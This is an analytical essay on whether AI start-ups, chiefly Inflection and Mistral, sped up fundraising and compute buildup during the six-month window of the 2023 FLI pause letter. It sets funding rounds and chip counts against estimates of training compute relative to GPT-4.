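# New AI companies' fundraising and computing clusters in the six months after the 2023 pause letter

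## What the pause letter asked for and what it left alone

In an open letter in spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked the world's AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than the language model GPT-4. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 on 14 March. The signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

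In June 2023, two young companies announced large funding rounds. Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded in California in early 2022, a year before the letter, raised $1.3 billion. Mistral AI, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded in Paris that spring, raised €105 million. The claim that the industry sped up just when FLI had asked it to pause is based on sums like these. How much they prove depends on what FLI had asked for, which was much narrower than the word "pause" suggests.

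### The request and its dates

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, called on every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" at once, for six months or longer. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". It set no maximum length for the pause and did not say what should happen if the work was unfinished after six months.

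The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, audited by outsiders and strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It wanted researchers to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. It also asked developers to help governments set up new regulators, rules on liability for harm, ways of marking AI-generated content, and tracking of "large pools of computational capability". In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, FLI conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped that companies racing each other would stop and work out together how to go on more safely.

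The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates the letter 22 March 2023, but most people heard of it a week later. One of the first press reports, Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023), appeared in *TIME* in the early hours of 29 March. The same day, GBH (2023), a public broadcaster in Boston, described the petition as "published Wednesday", the 29th. But the letter was already circulating by Tuesday night, when it had over 1,100 signatures according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023), a post on a philosophy news site. FLI explained that the letter had leaked onto social media while under embargo, and that some of the early names were false.

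The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gives Friday 22 September as the closing date, so the pause window runs from 22 March to 22 September 2023. The choice of starting date matters only for events in the last days of September, which fall outside the institute's window but inside one that starts a week later, with the press coverage.

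### What the request did not cover

The Future of Life Institute wrote in the letter that it was not asking for a halt to all AI development, only for "a stepping back from the dangerous race" towards ever larger models whose workings nobody understands. Two days after the press coverage began, the institute narrowed the request further, saying that research and development could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. Although the letter was addressed to "all AI labs", the request concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability", meaning the few companies able to train a system beyond GPT-4.

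Neither document includes a request to stop raising money, ordering chips, founding companies or training smaller models. A start-up could comply with FLI's requests and still spend the whole pause courting investors, hiring researchers and buying hardware for delivery in October. It could also train its first model, provided the model was weaker than GPT-4. FLI seems to have assumed that the companies and countries behind the leaders would carry on. It answered the worry that a pause would let other countries catch up by saying that six months is too short for that, which only makes sense if the others keep working. One of the signatories, Emad Mostaque, was running an AI start-up, Stability AI.

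Investment during the pause window was compatible with the letter's terms, even where it went against the letter's purpose. FLI quoted OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", where "compute" means computing power, and commented: "We agree. That point is now." A company that buys tens of thousands of chips to train a much bigger model is plainly preparing for the kind of growth that FLI wanted to limit. But the passage concerns computing power used to create models, not chips on order, and FLI did not include this limit in the request itself. Showing that a company defied the request therefore requires evidence of a training run.

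### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. Running the finished model for users is a separate job that also takes a lot of computing power, and FLI had no objection to it.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). For language models of the GPT type there is a handy rule of thumb:

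total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which the developer cuts the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two for the model's prediction and about four for working out how to correct it. Unlike FLOP, FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations that hardware performs per second.

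In 2023, the chip AI companies most wanted for training models was Nvidia's H100. At the numerical precision common in training, it can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion operations per second). One chip would still take far too long to train a large model, so companies network thousands of them into a cluster to work on the same training run. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed do about 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP.

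The chip count in this sum is the used capacity, meaning the chips a given training run occupied. Installed capacity (the chips a company has running) can be much larger, and announced capacity (the chips it says it will have) can be larger still. Press releases about clusters usually give the announced figure.

### Computation as a stand-in for power

Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so FLI needed a way to measure a model's power. In its FAQs, FLI answered this objection by saying that most researchers agreed the total computation used to train a model is "a good proxy for how powerful it is". A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold, though FLI did not specify one.

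The Future of Life Institute was also a little loose with its terms. The letter asked for a pause on models "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the same FAQs described it as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Size normally means the number of parameters, and by the rule of thumb above, a model with half the parameters and twice the training text takes as much computation to train. A lab could in principle have trained a model smaller than GPT-4 but more powerful.

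OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed much the same idea before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, when a senator asked him which systems should need a licence. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman calls a threshold of computation the easiest line to draw, though perhaps not the best. The threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient, since developers could then build more capable models with the same number of FLOP. Altman preferred to define thresholds by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, which he thought was more accurate but harder.

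Outsiders could not easily use the threshold to check whether labs were complying. Analysts usually estimate the computation used to train a model from its parameter count and the amount of training text, or from the chips used and how long they ran. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the total computation and how it had put together the training data, citing competition and safety. The public therefore had no official figure for the model that set the threshold, and even a rival lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess what the threshold was.

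Outsiders also could not learn much by watching for new models. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent "well over six months" on GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release, so the training must have finished by about September 2022. On the same timetable, a training run that broke the pause and ended in May 2023 would have become public around the end of the year, well after the pause window had closed. Watching the hardware would not have shown whether a lab was training a new model either, because the same chips can also serve an old one. At the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would prefer to have fewer users.

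Checking compliance properly would have required the right to inspect clusters and the tools to tell what they were doing. FLI knew that these were missing. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed better hardware monitoring among the things people would have time to work on during the pause. This made the request awkward, because the pause was supposed to be verifiable from the first day, but the means of verifying it were among the things FLI hoped to develop while it lasted. The gap was still there three years later. In 2026, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

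### How Google and OpenAI answered

Few people in the industry expected a pause. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*, a round-up of first reactions, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who saw no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up its models without government intervention, which he thought would be terrible policy. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, raised a similar doubt in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported on 31 March. Asked why he could not simply email Google's engineers and tell them to pause, he replied that it was unclear what this would achieve if other companies did not do the same, and that there was no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved".

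FLI's diagnosis was similar. It believed that the labs would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to stop alone, so it had asked for one that included all the key actors and had named governments as the fallback. But FLI hoped that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve the pressure, and Pichai did not offer to make one.

OpenAI's answer was more ambiguous. Perrigo noted that Altman's name had briefly appeared on the list of signatories and then vanished. No OpenAI employee had signed by 28 March. Altman spoke by video link at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event on 13 April, a date confirmed in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He said an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No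 Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* quotes him as replying, "We are not, and won't for some time".

This seemed close to what FLI wanted, since the leading company was not training its next big model. But Altman was only describing OpenAI's plans. He said "for some time" without giving an end date, and OpenAI could have changed its mind the following week without breaking a promise. Outsiders had no way to check the statement, and it did not bind any other lab. Altman also did not take up the joint safety protocols that were the purpose of the proposed pause. He agreed that safety standards had to rise as models became more capable, but did not think the letter was the "optimal way" to bring that about.

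FLI had set its limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4, whatever their makers called them, and a company can improve a model a great deal without giving it the next number. Altman said at the same event that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", which he thought raised safety issues that the letter had left out. Gizmodo's example was a plug-in, released in late March, that let the model browse the internet. Such an add-on needs no new frontier training run, so it probably fell outside FLI's request, but Altman did not say what else he had in mind.

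Altman repeated the point about GPT-5 over the following months. At the Senate hearing in May, he testified that OpenAI was not training it and had no plans to begin in the next six months, a period that ran to mid-November, well past the end of the pause window. In June, The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported the same message. If these statements were true, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the pause window, but it set that schedule without agreeing to a pause.

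## The money raised by Inflection, Mistral and others

Although OpenAI may not have worked on GPT-5 during the proposed six-month pause, investors were funding younger companies to catch up with it. Inflection raised by far the most.

### Inflection's $1.3 billion

On 29 June 2023, Inflection AI (2023) announced that it had raised $1.3 billion, bringing its total to $1.525 billion. The lead investors were Microsoft, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Nvidia. All but Nvidia had also invested in the company's first round, which raised $225 million in early 2022. The new deal valued the company at $4 billion, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Raises $1.3 Billion From Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* (2023).

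Investors backed Inflection before it had an established business. The company had about 30 employees when it launched its chatbot Pi in May, according to Konrad's *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*. Pi was free, and the company would not say how or when it would start charging. Burke's (2023) *Q2 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report*, a survey for the investment-data firm PitchBook, describes the round as primarily for building the computing cluster with 22,000 H100s.

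Nvidia's part in the deal was a little odd because it was both an investor in Inflection and a supplier. VentureBeat pointed out that Nvidia was the only new investor. It was already helping to build Inflection's hardware with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. If, for example, Nvidia put in $100 million and Inflection spent it on H100s, directly or through CoreWeave, Nvidia would get its cash back as sales revenue, less the cost of making the chips, and would still own the shares. An investor with nothing to sell to Inflection would have needed much more confidence in the company to pay the same price.

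Microsoft was in a similar position, since Inflection rented computing power from its cloud service, Azure. Inflection did not disclose how much of the $1.3 billion was cash. DailyAI's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion just 2 months after releasing its chatbot* (2023) cites a Reuters report that it was a mix of cash and cloud credit, which is a right to use a provider's computers up to a set value. The $1.3 billion therefore probably overstates how much new money outsiders were willing to risk, but not necessarily how much computing Inflection could afford, since cloud credit can only be spent on computing.

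Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, said of the deal, "In practice, it was a very traditional round," according to DailyAI. He said that no intellectual property had changed hands and that Inflection remained independent and free to work with whomever it wanted. This answers the concern that Microsoft or Nvidia had bought control of the company, but it doesn't address where the money would end up.

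### Mistral's €105 million

Mistral's round, announced on 13 June, was less than a tenth the size of Inflection's. It was still Europe's largest seed round ever, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom in The Irish Times' *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023), a reprint of a Financial Times story. The American venture capital firm Lightspeed led the round, and its *Building With Mistral* (2023) put the total at "over €105 million". Schmidt invested here too, as did the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and the state-backed bank Bpifrance.

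The same story gives a valuation of €240 million including the new money, which means the investors valued Mistral at about €135 million without it, although the company had no product and its first employee had started work eight days earlier. They were mainly paying for the three founders. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had worked on language models at DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had led the development of Meta's LLaMA models. Lightspeed's Antoine Moyroud thought that only 80 to 100 people in the world had comparable experience. Smith and Lewin (2023) report in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that others saw the round as a sign that investors were losing their judgement amid the hype.

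Mistral AI's founders made their pitch in *mistral.ai strategic memo* (2024), which dates from spring 2023, though the online copy carries the later year. They promised a European alternative to OpenAI that would publish some of its models for anyone to download and build on, while keeping the strongest for paying customers. They wanted, by the end of 2023, to beat the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT "by a large margin", along with the March version of Google's chatbot Bard. They planned to rent 1,536 H100s starting in September.

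Mistral's founders expected to need another 200 million to exceed GPT-4, and they hoped to raise it in the third quarter of 2024. Mistral therefore had no plans to exceed FLI's proposed limit until long after the six-month pause would have ended.

Sources give different dates for when Mistral began. École Polytechnique's *Mistral AI, the French AI nugget co-founded by two X alumni* (2023) gives February 2023, Mistral AI's own page, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, gives April, and Mobile World Live gives May. The May date fits the Financial Times' description of the company as four weeks old in mid-June.

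These dates probably mark different steps. The École Polytechnique article, from December, also says that Mistral had launched eight months earlier, so perhaps the founders joined forces in February and launched the company in April. The May date may refer to the legal founding or the start of full-time work. Mensch told Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that Mistral released its first model, which came out on 27 September, about four months after its founding, so he too seems to have been counting from late May.

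The idea for Mistral predates FLI's call for a pause, although by the later founding dates the company was started just after it. Fortune (2025) traces the idea partly to the summer of 2022, when Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, began pitching a state-backed AI non-profit. He later joined the three researchers, and they dropped the non-profit plan. Mensch told Gil that he and his co-founders had long had a company in mind and that "the hour came with GPT".

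### The other rounds

Several other AI companies raised large sums during the pause window. Most of the dates and amounts below come from Burke's report and its successor, *Q3 2023 Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Report* (Burke, 2023). *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I* (Shin and Kahn, 2023) gives only a rough size for Anthropic's round in May.

| Date (2023) | Company | Business | Amount |
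|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | CoreWeave | renting out Nvidia chips | $421 million |
| May | Anthropic | language models | hundreds of millions of dollars |
| 8 June | Cohere | language models | $270 million |
| 13 June | Mistral | language models | €105 million ($113 million) |
| 29 June | Inflection | language models, chatbot | $1.3 billion |
| 29 June | Runway | image and video generation | $141 million |
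| 3 July | Aleph Alpha | language models | $109 million |
| 31 August | AI21 Labs | language models | $155 million |
| 7 September | Imbue | AI agents | $212 million |

Inflection raised more than Cohere, Mistral, Runway, Aleph Alpha, AI21 Labs and Imbue combined, so any description of the summer's funding depends heavily on whether it includes Inflection.

The largest deal of the period came on 25 September, three days after FLI's closing date for the pause window, when Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic, more than all the rounds in the table combined. The deal falls inside the window if it is counted from the press coverage, and either way the two companies must have been negotiating while the window was still open. Burke puts such deals in a separate category because the technology giants commit money upfront for future purchases of their own cloud services, much as Nvidia funded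 a buyer of its chips.

### Whether funding sped up

A list of big rounds can't show whether fundraising accelerated after the letter, since there were big rounds before it too. Quarterly totals for AI companies worldwide, published by the investment-data firm CB Insights, allow a rough comparison. The firm's *State of AI* (2023) initially reported $5.4 billion for the first quarter of 2023, down 43% from the previous quarter, which implies about $9.5 billion for the last quarter of 2022. CB Insights later raised its figure for the first quarter of 2023 to $15.2 billion, mostly because of a $10 billion round for OpenAI in January. The later figures below come from Rolfe, in *Funding declines but generative AI sees upticks in deal count*, and Science & Enterprise's *Infographic* (2023).

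| Quarter | AI funding | Without OpenAI's January round | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | about $9.5 billion | about $9.5 billion | more than 554 |
| January–March 2023 | $15.2 billion | about $5.2 billion | 554 |
| April–June 2023 | $9.4 billion | $9.4 billion | 590 |
| July–September 2023 | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion | 501 |

Funding in the second quarter of 2023, which fell entirely inside the pause window, was 38% lower than in the first if OpenAI's round is counted and 81% higher if it isn't. The last quarter of 2022 is a better baseline because it has no such outlier. Funding in the second quarter was level with that baseline, and in the third it was somewhat lower. Investors had returned to their late-2022 pace after a weak winter, so funding had not accelerated much.

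PitchBook's figures are higher throughout because the firm defines AI broadly enough to include drones, self-driving cars and the payments company Stripe, which had built GPT-4 into its products. It recorded $21.1 billion for the third quarter, up 34% on the second, but the rise is about 9% without Amazon's $4 billion, which came after the pause window had closed.

Generative AI, the branch that includes chatbots and image generators, followed a similar pattern. According to PitchBook figures in CFO Dive, the number of deals fell from 146 in the second quarter to 107 in the third, while their total value rose 39% to $6.1 billion. Without Amazon's commitment, the total would have been $2.1 billion, less than half the second quarter's.

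Total funding can rise while the number of deals falls because a few companies take most of the money. Inflection's round was one of 590 deals that CB Insights counted in the second quarter, but it made up about 14% of the funding. The number of rounds of at least $100 million nearly tripled that quarter, to 22. The average deal in the first half of the year was $29 million, almost 50% larger than in 2022. But the median deal shrank from $4.5 million in 2022 to $4 million by the third quarter.

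AI start-ups were still better off than start-ups in other fields. Interest rates had risen sharply, and total venture funding fell 48% in the first half of 2023, with 19% fewer deals (Hu, 2023, *Venture capital pulls in its horns in first half of 2023*). In the third quarter, AI funding was 27% higher than a year earlier, while start-up funding overall was 31% lower, according to an earlier PitchBook count (McBride, 2023, *AI hype sends funding for the sector’s startups soaring to $17.9 billion*). By those figures, AI's share of all start-up funding rose from roughly 13% to 25% in a year, though Amazon also made its commitment in that quarter.

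That is probably the best evidence in the funding data for an acceleration. It shows investors moving towards AI, especially the few companies that train large models. But the comparison covers a whole year, about half of it before FLI published the letter.

### Money sought before the letter

On 3 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the date of the pause letter, the Financial Times reported that Inflection wanted to raise between $500 million and $675 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Inflection in talks to raise up to $675M* (2023) summarises the report, including Suleyman's reply that if Inflection decided to raise money, it would raise "the right amount". In May, the company declined to comment.

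Another chatbot start-up, Character.ai, was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars at the same time as Inflection, and Google had already put $300 million into Anthropic. Stability AI, whose chief executive would soon sign the pause letter, was trying to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Stability AI looks to raise funds at $4B valuation* (Roof, Bergen and Miller, 2023). In April, Fortune (2023) published PitchBook figures showing that the median valuation of generative AI companies had more than doubled, from $42.5 million in 2022 to $90 million in the year to 29 March, based on only nine deals. All nine closed before or just as the public learned of the letter.

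So the letter can't have caused the rush for money, and Inflection's round is better described as an existing plan that went ahead despite the letter. But the amount grew after March, and Inflection ended up raising about twice the top of the range in the Financial Times report. There is little sign that talk of dangerously powerful AI made the technology look more valuable to investors. Neither Inflection's announcement nor Lightspeed's mentions the letter, and Burke attributes the large rounds that spring to OpenAI's momentum. Inflection had also launched its first product in the meantime and gained Nvidia as an investor.

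Generative AI deals fell over the summer, but it would be just as hasty to credit the letter with that. Burke told CFO Dive that investors were still very interested, but that much of the funding had come early in the year and some of the leading companies now had plenty of money.

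## What was built and trained

When Inflection AI announced its $1.3 billion funding round, it said it was working with CoreWeave and Nvidia to build "the largest AI cluster in the world", with 22,000 H100s. The company had about 3,500 chips running at the time, and its largest known training run that year used 5,000.

### From 3,500 chips to 22,000

The June count comes from Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023), published two days before the funding news. MLPerf is an industry-standard speed test for AI hardware. According to Nvidia, 3,584 H100s completed the test's language-model task, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, in under 11 minutes.

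The 11-minute test covered only a small part of the work of training GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, 3,584 H100s would need about two and a half days for that. Still, the result is good evidence that the chips existed and could work together on one model.

CoreWeave, a cloud company, operated the cluster, and Inflection helped to develop and tune it. Nvidia also described the cluster as "commercially available". "Inflection's cluster" is therefore best understood as computing power that Inflection had commissioned from CoreWeave.

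Suleyman gave the next count in an interview published around the start of September 2023 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He said Inflection had 6,000 H100s in operation and would have 22,000 by December, adding 1,000 to 2,000 every month. But even 2,000 a month for four months would have brought the total to only 14,000, so either CoreWeave was due to deliver a very large batch at the end or one of the numbers was wrong.

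On 22 November, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) announced a model trained on 5,000 H100s. The company was looking forward to training larger models on "the full capacity of our 22,000 GPU cluster", but it is unclear from this how many of the chips were in place. It is also doubtful that Inflection ever had the world's largest AI cluster, because Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* lists a Microsoft machine with 14,400 H100s that same month.

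There seems to be no public confirmation that CoreWeave installed all 22,000 chips for Inflection. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and the remaining company tried to offload some of its computing capacity. It also sought a partial refund from CoreWeave, according to an unnamed source in SCMP's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the deal and had access to both companies' internal documents. It notes in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Microsoft acquired computing clusters as part of the arrangement, but it removed the details from the public version.

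Microsoft may later have used some of the chips. It trained its first models under Suleyman in a CoreWeave data centre near Portland, Oregon, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Dataconomy's *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2025) gives the number of chips for one of them. Neither source identifies these as Inflection's H100s. Even if they were, 15,000 is well short of 22,000. The highest count of installed chips that anyone at Inflection gave is Suleyman's 6,000.

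### How long a GPT-4 would have taken

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, estimates the computation behind GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that estimate, it is easy to work out how long a cluster would need to do the same amount of work:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) gives a top speed of 22 exaFLOPS (22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) for the full cluster at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, the 22,000 chips would do 8.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.4 million seconds, or about 28 days.

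| H100s | What the number refers to | Time to match GPT-4's estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | Mistral's planned rental from September 2023 | about 395 days |
| 3,584 | Inflection's speed test, June 2023 | about 170 days |
| 5,000 | Inflection-2's training run | about 120 days |
| 6,000 | Inflection's running chips, around September 2023 | about 100 days |
| 22,000 | Inflection's announced cluster | about 28 days |

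With the 22,000 chips it had announced, Inflection could have repeated GPT-4's training several times during the pause window. With the chips it had installed in June, it would have needed nearly the whole window to repeat it once. In the 87 days between the June count and 22 September, even 6,000 chips running continuously would have supplied only about 86% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

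This calculation doesn't prove that Inflection stayed below the limit, because it assumes 16-bit numbers. H100s can do up to twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which Inflection used to train Inflection-2. The company may also have had some chips running before June. And FLI had asked labs to pause training, so a run that started in September and was due to pass GPT-4 in December would also have gone against its request.

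3DTested's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* quotes Suleyman, via Reuters, as saying that the full cluster was about "three times more compute than what was used to train all of GPT-4". But this compares a rate, the number of operations the cluster can perform per second, with a total, the number of operations used to train GPT-4.

Any cluster can do three times the work of GPT-4's training if it runs for long enough. At 40% utilisation, 22,000 H100s would take about 83 days. Suleyman probably meant that the cluster would be about three times as fast as the one OpenAI had used. That is a claim about how quickly Inflection could train a model, not about the size of any model it had trained or would train.

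### The models and the letter's threshold

Inflection-1, the model that powered Pi in the summer of 2023, was well below GPT-4. Inflection did not say how much computation it used to train the model, but called it the best in its "compute class" and compared it with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, among others. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 took five times as much computation as GPT-3.5, so Inflection-1 probably took at most about a fifth as much as GPT-4.

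Inflection-2 came much closer to GPT-4 in training compute. Inflection AI put the figure at about 10²⁵ FLOP, just under half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The company called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, after GPT-4. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Inflection-2 scored 89.0 and GPT-4 scored 95.3, but the scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI used a private set of questions.

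Inflection may have trained this model partly during the pause window. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, or as little as a month with 8-bit numbers. The run could have begun in late September or October if it ended just before the announcement, but an earlier start seems more likely because Suleyman already mentioned a "new pretraining run, which is much larger" in the interview.

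In the same interview, while the pause window was still open, he also said, "We're training models that are bigger than GPT-4, right?" Taken literally, this would mean that Inflection was doing what FLI had asked labs not to do. But a few minutes earlier, he had said that Inflection would be significantly larger than GPT-4 "in time", once it had finished its training run. The model the company then released took less than half of GPT-4's estimated computation. I can't rule out a larger run that Inflection never released, but the simplest explanation is that he was describing plans.

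Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, five days after the pause window closed, so it must have done most or all of the training inside the window. But the model was tiny compared with GPT-4, with about 7 billion parameters. By a rule of thumb for estimating training compute, Mistral would have had to train it on 500 trillion tokens to match the compute used for GPT-4, which is hundreds of times more text than developers were using at the time.

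There is therefore no evidence that Inflection-1, Inflection-2 or Mistral 7B exceeded GPT-4 in computation or ability. If any company crossed FLI's line in those six months, it was probably an established one such as Google, not a start-up that had just raised money. Google was training its Gemini models that summer, and Suleyman thought it should declare how many FLOP their training used. When Google announced the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, it reported better scores than GPT-4's on most benchmarks.

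### The forecast of models 100 times larger

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that, with the computing power Inflection had, its models would be "100x larger than the current frontier models in the next 18 months", or by about March 2025. If he was comparing them with GPT-4 and measuring size by training computation, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Inflection's cluster could not have done this. Training a single model on all 22,000 H100s for the full 18 months would have used about 20 times GPT-4's training computation at 16-bit precision, or at most 40 times with 8-bit numbers. Reaching 100 times would have taken seven and a half years at 16-bit precision. The forecast only makes sense if Suleyman expected to get far more chips or was counting something other than computation.

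In March 2024, Inflection released Inflection-2.5, which it said approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training computation. Willison (2024) remarked in *Inflection-2.5*, a post on his software blog, that he hadn't known it was public how much computation GPT-4's training took. If Inflection used a figure close to Epoch AI's, training Inflection-2.5 took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than Inflection-2, and the improvement must have come mostly from better data or methods.

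Less than two weeks later, on 19 March, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The CMA understood these hires to be almost all of Inflection's team. Microsoft agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to the Bloomberg story in SCMP. The investors got their money back with a modest return.

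Microsoft argued that it had only hired people on the open labour market. The CMA disagreed and treated the deal as a merger, because a team and its know-how are the core of a business like Inflection's. But it cleared the deal in September 2024 because it found Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by UK web visits, with a share below 5%. In August 2024, what remained of Inflection had announced that it would limit free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips.

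Suleyman continued building models at Microsoft, but not the ones he had forecast. The Information reported that MAI-1 was a new Microsoft model, separate from those Inflection had released. Microsoft unveiled a preview version in August 2025, about five months after the 18 months ended. On the 15,000 H100s used to train it, a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken 11 years. Microsoft arranged a much larger supply of chips for its model-building teams only later that year. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Bets $33 Billion on Neoclouds to Ease AI Crunch* (2025) reports a deal for more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips.

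The rest of the industry did not reach that scale in time either. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 24 times the estimate for GPT-4.

### Mistral after the pause window

Mistral stayed independent and, according to Mistral AI, closed further funding rounds in December 2023, June 2024 and September 2025. *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes* (Rojas, 2025) reports that the 2024 round raised €600 million and valued the company at almost €6 billion. That valuation was about 25 times the one from June 2023, and the round was three times the size of the one the founders had planned to raise to surpass GPT-4.

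Mistral was still small next to its American rivals. Rojas puts recent rounds by OpenAI and xAI at around $6 billion each, ten times Mistral's. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that had also raised money in the six months after the pause letter, gave up on building large language models in September 2024 and turned to consulting.

Mistral's computing power also grew, partly through CoreWeave, which had run Inflection's cluster. By 2025 Mistral was training models on Nvidia's GB200 chips at CoreWeave. Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, told Nvidia that the chips had doubled performance for one common type of model without further tuning. Mistral launched Mistral Compute in June 2025, and by 2026 it was offering customers computing power alongside its models.

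### Whether growth changed in 2023

Two start-ups are too few to show whether the industry as a whole sped up, but Epoch AI's long-run data on training runs show no obvious break in 2023. The computation used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. At the fivefold rate, training runs grow about 11-fold in 18 months, far short of Suleyman's figure of 100-fold.

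But a single growth rate fitted to several years of data can hide a change that lasted only a few months. At fivefold a year, training compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 in six months. Inflection-2 and GPT-4 differ by almost that much, so a brief speed-up or slowdown would be hard to see among individual models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise found too little data to tell whether the trend was changing over a period as short as the 2020s.

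According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures are much better evidence of an acceleration than Inflection's announcement because they are for the whole industry. Epoch AI links the surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both preceded the pause letter, and to the arrival of the H100. However, the figures cover all of 2023 and include chips for running models as well as training them.

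The surge also looks temporary. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyzed 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware costs and power needs doubled every year. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5-fold a year, so chip sales have since settled at about the rate at which AI supercomputers were already growing.

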